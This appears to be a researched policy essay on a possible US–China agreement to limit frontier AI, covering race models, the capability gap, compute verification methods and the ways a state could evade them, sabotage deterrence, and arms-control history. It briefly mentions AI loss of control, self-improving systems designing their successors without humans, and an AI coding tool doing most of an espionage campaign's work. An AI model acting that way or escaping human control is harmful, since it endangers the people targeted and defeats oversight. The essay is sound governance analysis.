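In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can observe and respond to each other over time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, and if it is high, only pacing can. In this model secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities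 can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness may encourage rivals to race when they have no deal, but still help them keep a deal once they have one.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The model compares what a country gains by rushing with the harm from the danger to everyone. Suppose rushing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and first place is worth 100 points more than second. Rushing then gains the country 30 points. If the harm is less than 30 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is more, mutual caution is stable as long as each expects it of the other.

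In another RAND model, described in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added risks that accumulate over time and found that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

### When one side is ahead

The United States and China aren't equals, and a freeze would lock in the American lead. Suppose the invented numbers stay the same, except that the United States has a 70% chance of winning if both race, and a freeze is worth 55 points to the United States and 25 to China. The United States then prefers the freeze once p is above 0.09, and China once it is above 0.04. An unequal deal can suit both sides if it roughly matches what they expect from a race. But China would be much more tempted to cheat, because it would gain from racing alone until p reached 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the United States.

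Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 80% and China puts its own at 50%, the two estimates add up to 130%. The same freeze then appeals to both countries only if p is above about 0.17, and no division of the 80 points would satisfy both if p is below 0.15.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on superintelligence, examines a similar imbalance. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The preprint assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure the technology is feasible, its formulas give the following results.

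- Two equal states would each pause, provided the other did, once a catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- If the leader had an 88% chance of winning, it would pause even while its rival raced once a catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad. The follower would keep racing until it was about 3.6 times as bad.

On these assumptions, China would be harder to persuade than the United States, contrary to the usual view that the leader has the most to lose. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause slows the leader without necessarily ending its lead. In the pacing strategy they describe, the leader stops at a chosen level of risk while the follower keeps racing, possibly until it catches up, which Washington has shown no willingness to allow.

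### How big is the gap?

The American lead looks solid when measured in time. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but figures from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

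The US lead over China looks small in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers put it at 2.7% in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These figures don't form a trend, since the methods may differ. They can also be consistent with a lag of eight months, because the last few per cent can take a long time to gain when the best models all score near the top of a test.

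The disagreement matters for a bargain because each side can choose the measure that makes it look stronger. A US government evaluator reports that China is falling behind, while a Chinese state newspaper reports that the gap is the smallest on record. If officials believe their own side's figures, both sides will overestimate their chances in the AI race.

Many people in Washington err in the other direction, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI. Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. They pointed to Chinese strengths that Qian thinks matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Fears of losing talent also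 seem exaggerated, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025.

In the invented model, a state that expects to lose the race should be keener on a mutual limit, because it has less to gain from racing. Fear of China is a reason to race only if people also assume that China would break the deal or that a pause would bind only the United States. Qian's evidence suggests that a longer lead wouldn't necessarily reassure people who fear China, which counts against the plan to widen the lead first and then slow down.

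### How much danger do the governments see?

Neither government appears to have published an estimate of p. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers. In the invented model, that figure falls well inside the range where both states want a deal and are tempted to break it. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both countries had expressed concern about AI's risks by September. Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI, Kratsios dismisses existential risk, and Trump has taken different views on consecutive days.

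A government that put p at 0.3 and would welcome a mutual halt would still race if it expected its rival to. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the two governments are racing because they think the danger is small or because they don't trust each other to stop. A serious offer of mutual restraint would help to settle the question, but neither government has made one.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders see the danger as increasing. They cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's executive order and the safety institutes that governments founded after the Bletchley summit. Much of that evidence is out of date in Washington. Trump revoked the order, and his administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which is now called CAISI.

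### Signs that both want to be ahead

Governments may also care more about their position relative to a rival than about their own gains. If Washington and Beijing cared only about the difference between them, an outcome that gave each 40 points would be worth nothing to either, and neither would mind a disaster that hurt both equally. No government is that single-minded, but much of their behaviour leans this way. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China. US controls on advanced chips, which Washington tightened again in November, exist largely to preserve that lead.

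American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which Beijing denies. If distillation works well, it weakens the case for racing, because each American advance also helps Chinese developers. But it gives Washington another reason to restrict access to American models.

China's own conduct is further evidence of this. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. The tool did 80 to 90% of the work on its own, as Dodge and Hochberg recount.

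The most drastic American restriction came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called extending export controls to AI models unprecedented and noted that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its letter as saying a licence was "no longer required".

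This is weaker evidence of a race with China than it first appears, because the order applied equally to British, Japanese and Chinese customers. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an early version of Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so officials may mainly have feared what anyone could do with such a model. Still, the government was willing to cut off an American company's customers worldwide, though only for 18 days.

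### Facts that fit the race model badly

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A state in a two-player race wouldn't do this, because chips are the main thing its rival lacks. His administration had already scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports to much of the world, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. China hesitated over the American conditions and favoured its own suppliers, whereas a follower desperate to catch up would presumably have bought every chip it could. Both choices could be attempts to win a longer race, with Washington trying to keep China dependent on American chips and Beijing trying to avoid that dependence. But then almost any decision could count as racing, and the race model would predict very little.

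Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to copy, including Americans. This makes sense if they want customers or a reputation, but it would be strange if they thought the models gave China a decisive strategic advantage.

States aren't single actors either. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several overlapping races between states, companies and researchers, each with its own incentives. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China whether or not the sales benefit the United States. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. Leaders might therefore reject a deal that would benefit their country because it would lose them donors or votes, or accept a poor one for the sake of a successful summit.

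The United States and China also lead in different areas of AI. According to Stanford figures reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the United States is ahead in leading models and private investment, while China is ahead in published research, patents and industrial robots. China also added about ten times as much power capacity as the United States in 2025, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading them through the economy. If so, China would lose less by coming second at the frontier than the winner-take-all models assume. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states would each join a mutual pause only if the harm from a catastrophe were at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Reducing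 the winner's advantage by 30% halves that threshold to 0.8.

Different goals also create room for trades. China could accept a limit on frontier development in exchange for chips that help it use AI more widely, and the United States would keep its lead in the models it cares about most. But the same chips can often train a frontier model too, so the United States would be supplying the means to break the deal. China would also be giving up frontier development for chips that it increasingly makes at home.

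## Could compliance be verified?

An agreement on frontier AI would hold only if each side had a good chance of catching the other cheating. Governments could probably reach that point within a few years for the largest training runs. Smaller runs are much harder to find, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability.

### What an inspection gives away

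Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to stop arming, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also show a rival what to attack, copy or steal.

In one model of arms control, a state that could arm makes a deal with a state that monitors it. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. But they mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If they reveal a lot, there may be no level that both sides can accept.

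Inspectors have to search more thoroughly when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods. Each visit also risks exposing more if the weapon is kept near other secrets. Frontier AI has most of these features. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to curb military competition over a technology without losing its civilian benefits. Governments are therefore unlikely to ban large data centres outright, so they would have to find out what happens inside them.

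Model weights are probably the most valuable secret at an inspected site, because a spy who copies them has the model itself, not just plans for building one. Algorithms are hard to protect from human inspectors, who could remember a training technique after they leave. Military work is sensitive even if nobody sees the data, because power readings might reveal that an intelligence agency was unusually busy before an operation.

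Counting chips reveals much less than checking what they compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, consider information about who owns the chips less sensitive than information about what the chips do. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. An agreement that limits hardware should therefore be easier to inspect than one that limits what the hardware computes.

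### Six ways to check

Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres are used only as their owners say, and find any undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues note that a country that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if the country can hide a large one.

The readiness ratings below draw mainly on Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed 20 mechanisms.

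| Method | Detects | Misses | Gives away | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Missing or moved chips | Older chips nobody registered; what the chips do | Who owns how many chips, and where | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Location and size | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips at known sites | Activity between visits; hidden sites | Layout, and perhaps military customers | Available now |
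| Hardware that attests to workloads | Which code and data a chip used | Chips without the feature, or with a flaw in it | Little, if the hardware is secure | Years away |
| Network taps and sensors | Work that doesn't match a declaration | Small secret runs; hidden sites | Data traffic, unless both sides trust the device | Needs more research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff let slip | Available now, but of unclear reliability |

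A chip registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that new chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. China would also have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to inspection. Software could then check roughly where each chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message, and because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

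Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the equipment looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis and assumes nobody was hiding anything. They think that if a government tried to hide a site, outsiders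 couldn't rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records can help, but getting them requires the utility's cooperation, and a cryptocurrency mine can look like a data centre in them.

Inspectors could visit known sites without any new technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools for ideas that AI inspectors could borrow. The agency checks nuclear plants for hidden rooms during construction and installs tamper-evident cameras, and both methods would suit a data centre. But an inspector who counts 10,000 chips still can't tell whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

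Chips could be used to verify compliance. Some can already produce a signed record of the software they run, and a complete record would let a company prove how much compute a training run used without handing over the model. Inspectors could also test a model without seeing its weights, receiving only a pass or fail result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used an early version of this kind of test in a pilot with Anthropic.

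The difficulty is that the government under inspection would have physical possession of the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. China would also have to trust chips designed in California, and the United States would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. Ansari reports an estimate that chips with a secure compute meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing older chips would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s.

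Monitoring devices separate from the chip don't rely on its security. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between servers, and a sensor measures how much power the servers draw. Inspectors compare the readings with what the company declared. They can also rerun random stretches of a training run to see whether they get roughly the same result. To protect the model's weights, they could do this on a small cluster that they supply and operate, in a room the host guards, so that little more than the verdict leaves the room.

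Both sides would have to examine these devices for hidden functions, and precise monitoring might need one for every chip, or millions in all. Even then, the readings would have a margin of error that could conceal a small run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer design that monitors only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It isn't meant to find undeclared data centres.

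Finally, large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, probably not including the people who built the data centres. Inspectors could interview staff, reward tips and meet employees regularly in person, so that a government couldn't easily silence them. These measures could begin quickly and might expose hidden sites as well as false records. But a government that screens and watches its staff closely can keep a secret longer, and fewer people will be available to interview as AI does more of the engineering.

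*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. It makes several worst-case assumptions, including that companies will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. It is much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, which move around and contain military secrets. Funding for verification has been very small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of hardware after a 2025 announcement.

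### What a training run needs

A rough calculation shows which training runs these methods could catch. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and a training run uses 40% of this capacity for 90 days. One chip then completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Suppose also that each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling, and that training becomes three times as efficient every year, in line with the estimate MIRI cites.

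| Training run | Chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The same result as 5 × 10²⁶, three years later | 6,000 | 8 MW |

The 225 MW run would be very hard to hide today because it needs more than 20 times the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. The roughly one million untraced chips would be enough for six such runs, but one owner would have to gather 160,000 of them for a single run. A violator could train more slowly, but a run lasting a full year would still take about 40,000 chips and 55 MW.

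Spreading the chips over 50 sites would hide them better, because each site would draw only 4.5 MW. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, so it is uncertain how well this would work with them. Fifty secret sites would also need many more builders and technicians, any of whom might reveal the project.

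The level of a cap therefore determines which verification methods matter. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals with strict caps on training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A run just above 10²⁷ would take about 320,000 chips and 450 MW. A run just above either lower cap would be too small for satellites to find reliably, so inspectors would depend on registries and informants.

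After three years of improvement in training methods, a developer could match today's 225 MW run with 8 MW, well within a cap fixed at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. How much this matters depends on the cap's purpose. A fixed cap could still stop either country from pulling ahead, because developers who obeyed it would have the better methods too. A secret cluster of 6,000 chips would only reproduce a result they had already surpassed. To beat them, a cheat with the same methods would still need more than 160,000 chips for 90 days.

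To keep a dangerous AI ability out of everyone's reach, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year. Within three years, inspectors would be searching for sites that satellites can't reliably find. The cap could fall more slowly if governments restricted research into better methods, as MIRI proposes, but research is harder to monitor than chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, and would instead use it to supervise the most advanced models while people prepare defences against them.

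Secure meters built into chips would still work under a low cap, because each chip keeps its own count. But they may come too late. If companies began developing them now, they would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to an estimate that Ansari reports. If efficiency kept tripling every year until then, which is far from certain, a run that takes 160,000 chips today would need about 380 at the start of that period and 25 at the end. A cheat could then use old chips that had no meter.

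### Would governments allow it?

Even a reliable verification method is useless if governments won't permit it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues similarly that, in arms control generally, rivals must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to make it enforceable. The three governments' views on inspection of their own AI data centres must mostly be inferred from what they have said and done elsewhere.

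Trump's offer to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons doesn't commit him to opening American data centres to inspectors. The United States rejected inspections under that ban in 2001, partly for fear of exposing business secrets and national security information. AI companies and the Pentagon would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors.

Washington has more interest in checking American chips abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections as relatively established and suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. They would be a useful technical trial but a weaker political one, because other countries would be opening their data centres to the United States without the United States opening its own.

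China accepts chemical weapons inspectors but distrusts American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip, after US lawmakers called for exported chips to report their location. Some proposed chips would also shut down or slow down unless an authority renewed their licence. Ansari expects many states to refuse to give anyone that power. A tap or meter that only records would be easier for China to accept, provided its engineers could take it apart first. The same is probably true of Russia, since Putin insists that Russian specialists must control domestic AI at every stage.

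Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. Exempting them would leave an obvious loophole, but including them would mean letting a rival's equipment near classified work. One compromise would be to exempt a fixed number of chips from inspection. Under the same assumptions as before, 20,000 chips would take about two years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Negotiators would have to reduce the number of exempt chips as training became more efficient, which armed forces would resist.

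### How much checking is enough?

Optimists reply that incomplete verification can be enough if cheating takes a long time or gains little, and Coe and Vaynman's model supports this. In their example, a state that is good at nuclear technology needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred weapons than under a complete ban, because cheating on the ban would change the balance of power more. A high cap on compute should similarly need less monitoring than a ban on frontier training.

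Inspectors also have more chances to find a secret project the longer it takes. Suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month. They would catch a three-month project 27% of the time and a twelve-month project 72% of the time. Gathering 160,000 chips and 225 MW in secret would probably take many months before training even began, so the project could easily last a year. Fairly weak monitoring would then have more than a 50% chance of detecting it, the level that removed the gain from cheating in the invented race when the risk of catastrophe was 10%.

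Combining methods helps too. Six independent methods that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance. Baker and colleagues call their six approaches "largely independent", but a capable security service could silence staff, disguise a building and tamper with chips at the same time, so the combined chance would be lower.

The optimists' reply is weaker for small projects. A government that already had 6,000 unregistered chips in an ordinary-looking building could finish such a project in three months. It could also save time by starting from a model that the treaty allowed instead of training one from scratch. A government that mainly feared falling behind might accept a 72% chance of catching a cheat, since one secret run might not decide the race. A government that believed, as MIRI does, that a single forbidden model could kill everyone would want much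 better odds.

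## Would an agreement be enforced, and would it last?

No outside body could make the United States, China or Russia keep an AI agreement. The other parties could try to punish a violator, but most of the penalties they could use are weak, slow or dangerous. A deal would therefore last only as long as each government preferred it to an open race. The nuclear powers have kept some agreements for decades on that basis. An agreement on frontier AI would be harder to sustain, because a government that cheated might need only months to gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

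### Who could punish a great power?

The United States, China and Russia can each veto any Security Council measure against itself. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on the Council anyway, since a party that suspects another of cheating can ask the Council to investigate. No state tried this against the Soviet Union, which would surely have vetoed an inquiry. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use the procedure, with claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

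Trade sanctions don't need the Council's approval. In 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking when Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer intrusions for a time, but in late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had already applied much of the pressure it might have threatened to use.

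China can also retaliate. When US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, China responded with tariffs of 125% and export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments agreed a truce the following month. Neither would be keen to start another trade dispute over an ambiguous reading from a data centre.

Chip sanctions have a different weakness, which is that Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so China would not avoid the penalty by obeying the rules. To gain leverage, Washington would have to sell China more chips under the agreement and stop if China cheated. International law lets a party suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another, and quarterly deliveries would mean that China always had something to lose. China could make its rare earth supplies conditional in the same way. But China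 would keep the chips already delivered, and in the hypothetical race described earlier, a penalty worth half the prize failed to deter cheating even when detection was certain. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would probably value winning far more than the next delivery of chips.

Pressure on companies might work better than pressure on states. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as distinct hardware. Companies that refused would risk losing lucrative markets, though a government could compensate them for the lost sales. The agreement also wouldn't limit how powerful companies' models become.

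### Sabotaging a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher penalty, sabotage. They think the only country with superintelligence could dominate every other country, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage any country's project before it got that far, and a government that expected this would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

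The sabotage would start with covert operations to spoil training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest a red line where a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human involvement. They expect sabotage to work because large data centres are hard to put underground and security at most laboratories is lax.

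Critics doubt that anyone would carry out the threat against a nuclear power. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Even before China had a bomb, Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking its nuclear sites, which American officials had considered in 1963 and 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, like China then, couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

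Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine a war over an "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. That moment may be hard to identify. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

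Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when limits are vague. Nobody knows how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. But attacking a power grid requires a government decision, whereas a company can routinely automate a little more of its research each month.

A government that believed the threat might still ignore it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a country loses its project whether it halts the work or is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending a project is expensive and slows it down, and that limited sabotage would give a warning before anyone resorted to missiles. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects learned to resist limited sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the balance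 would become dangerously unstable.

A treaty would make the threat of sabotage somewhat more credible. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, sabotage can prevent smarter-than-human AI only if rivals can spot dangerous progress and stop it in time. A cap on compute would give them an agreed limit, and inspectors could report violations. Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a last resort within a treaty than as a replacement for one, though attacking a nuclear power would be just as dangerous with a treaty as without one.

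Mazarr instead wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to harden, hide and disperse its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of progress. Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, but hidden and scattered data centres are harder to inspect, which would make a cap harder to enforce.

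### When an agreement enforces itself

Without a reliable outside enforcer, each side in a deal between rivals needs its own reason to comply. Usually, the reason is that if one side cheats, the other will leave, and both will be worse off. In a hypothetical deal, complying is worth 10 points a year to each side, cheating unnoticed is worth 20, and an open race is worth 4. A side caught after one year of cheating has gained 10 points, but then loses 6 for each further year the deal would have lasted. It would have done better to comply if the deal would have lasted at least two more years. If detection takes three years, the cheating side gains 30 points, and complying would have been better only if the deal would have lasted more than five more years.

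*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) argues that this kind of reciprocity works only when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, can tell cooperation from cheating, and can respond in kind. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs but not small ones. Each country could respond to a breach by restarting its own runs, since it would still have its chips. But China has far less compute than the United States, so Washington would fear a Chinese exit less than Beijing would fear an American one, unless Washington thought a Chinese AI accident would hurt Americans too.

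The weakest point is the expectation that the sides will have to keep dealing with each other. If a few months of secret training gave one side permanent dominance, it would never have to face the other's response. Experts disagree about how quickly this could happen. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Months or years would allow time to detect a breach and react. If it took only days or weeks, inspectors would have to detect the preparations, because it would be too late to react once the breakout had begun.

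Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required three months' notice. If an AI treaty did the same and a large training run took another 90 days, the other side would have six months to prepare and could begin its own run on the same day as the country that left. The two countries would then be back in their earlier race, which gives them a reason to stay in the treaty if both disliked that race.

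Nuclear deterrence offers a comparison. A country that strikes first must expect any surviving enemy missiles to hit it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of trying. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), because the winner would dominate in every field and the loser couldn't retaliate.

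James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks decoys, concealment and other countermeasures would keep a well-prepared nuclear arsenal safe even from a country with far better AI. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race would still be safe from invasion, so a breach of the agreement would be serious but wouldn't lead to permanent defeat. An agreement could then be self-enforcing, much as nuclear agreements were. But leaders would also have to believe their arsenals were safe, because a government that feared permanent defeat would act on that fear.

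### The arms-control record

The three powers have often broken, left or refused arms agreements. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The United States had suspected cheating but stayed in the convention, since Nixon had concluded in 1969 that the country didn't need biological weapons. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in July 2001. A government that thought its rival was secretly building a decisive AI system would be very unlikely to stay in an agreement as the United States did.

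Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Complaints and sanctions on two Russian companies did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

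New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the warhead limit. A dispute outside the treaty had ended the inspections, and a crisis over Taiwan could easily disrupt an AI agreement in the same way.

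New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says he made no attempt to negotiate a successor. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). By December no negotiations had begun, despite the promise of a dialogue in the Shenzhen declaration.

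The United States wants China in any new nuclear arms treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said China had taken advantage of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal, according to NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would not join "at this stage" because its nuclear forces are on a "totally different scale", according to Prothom Alo's *China rejected calls to enter nuclear talks after US-Russia treaty lapses*. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, The New Indian Express reports.

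Beijing could use the same argument about compute. The United States has about five times as much as China in the largest known clusters, a smaller gap than in warheads but still a wide one. China has agreed to talk about AI, though it refuses to talk about its nuclear weapons. Still, its nuclear position suggests that it would reject a freeze and ask the United States to cut first.

Other agreements have held for decades, including one that no treaty in force requires.

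| Agreement | Since | Which of the three take part | Why it has probably held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases there | 1961 | All | The continent has little military value, and members can inspect each other's stations |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests | 1963 | United States and Russia | Other countries can detect the banned tests, and underground testing could continue |
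| Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit | 1967 | All | Missiles on Earth do the same job |
| Informal halt to nuclear test explosions | 1996 | All | If one country tested, the others would feel free to follow |

The informal halt to nuclear testing is the clearest case of a self-enforcing agreement, though it may not have held perfectly. DiNanno accused China of secretly conducting a test on 22 June 2020, and Trump has talked of resuming American tests. A single nuclear test gains a country little, so a suspected breach didn't immediately end everyone else's restraint, but one secret AI training run could matter far more.

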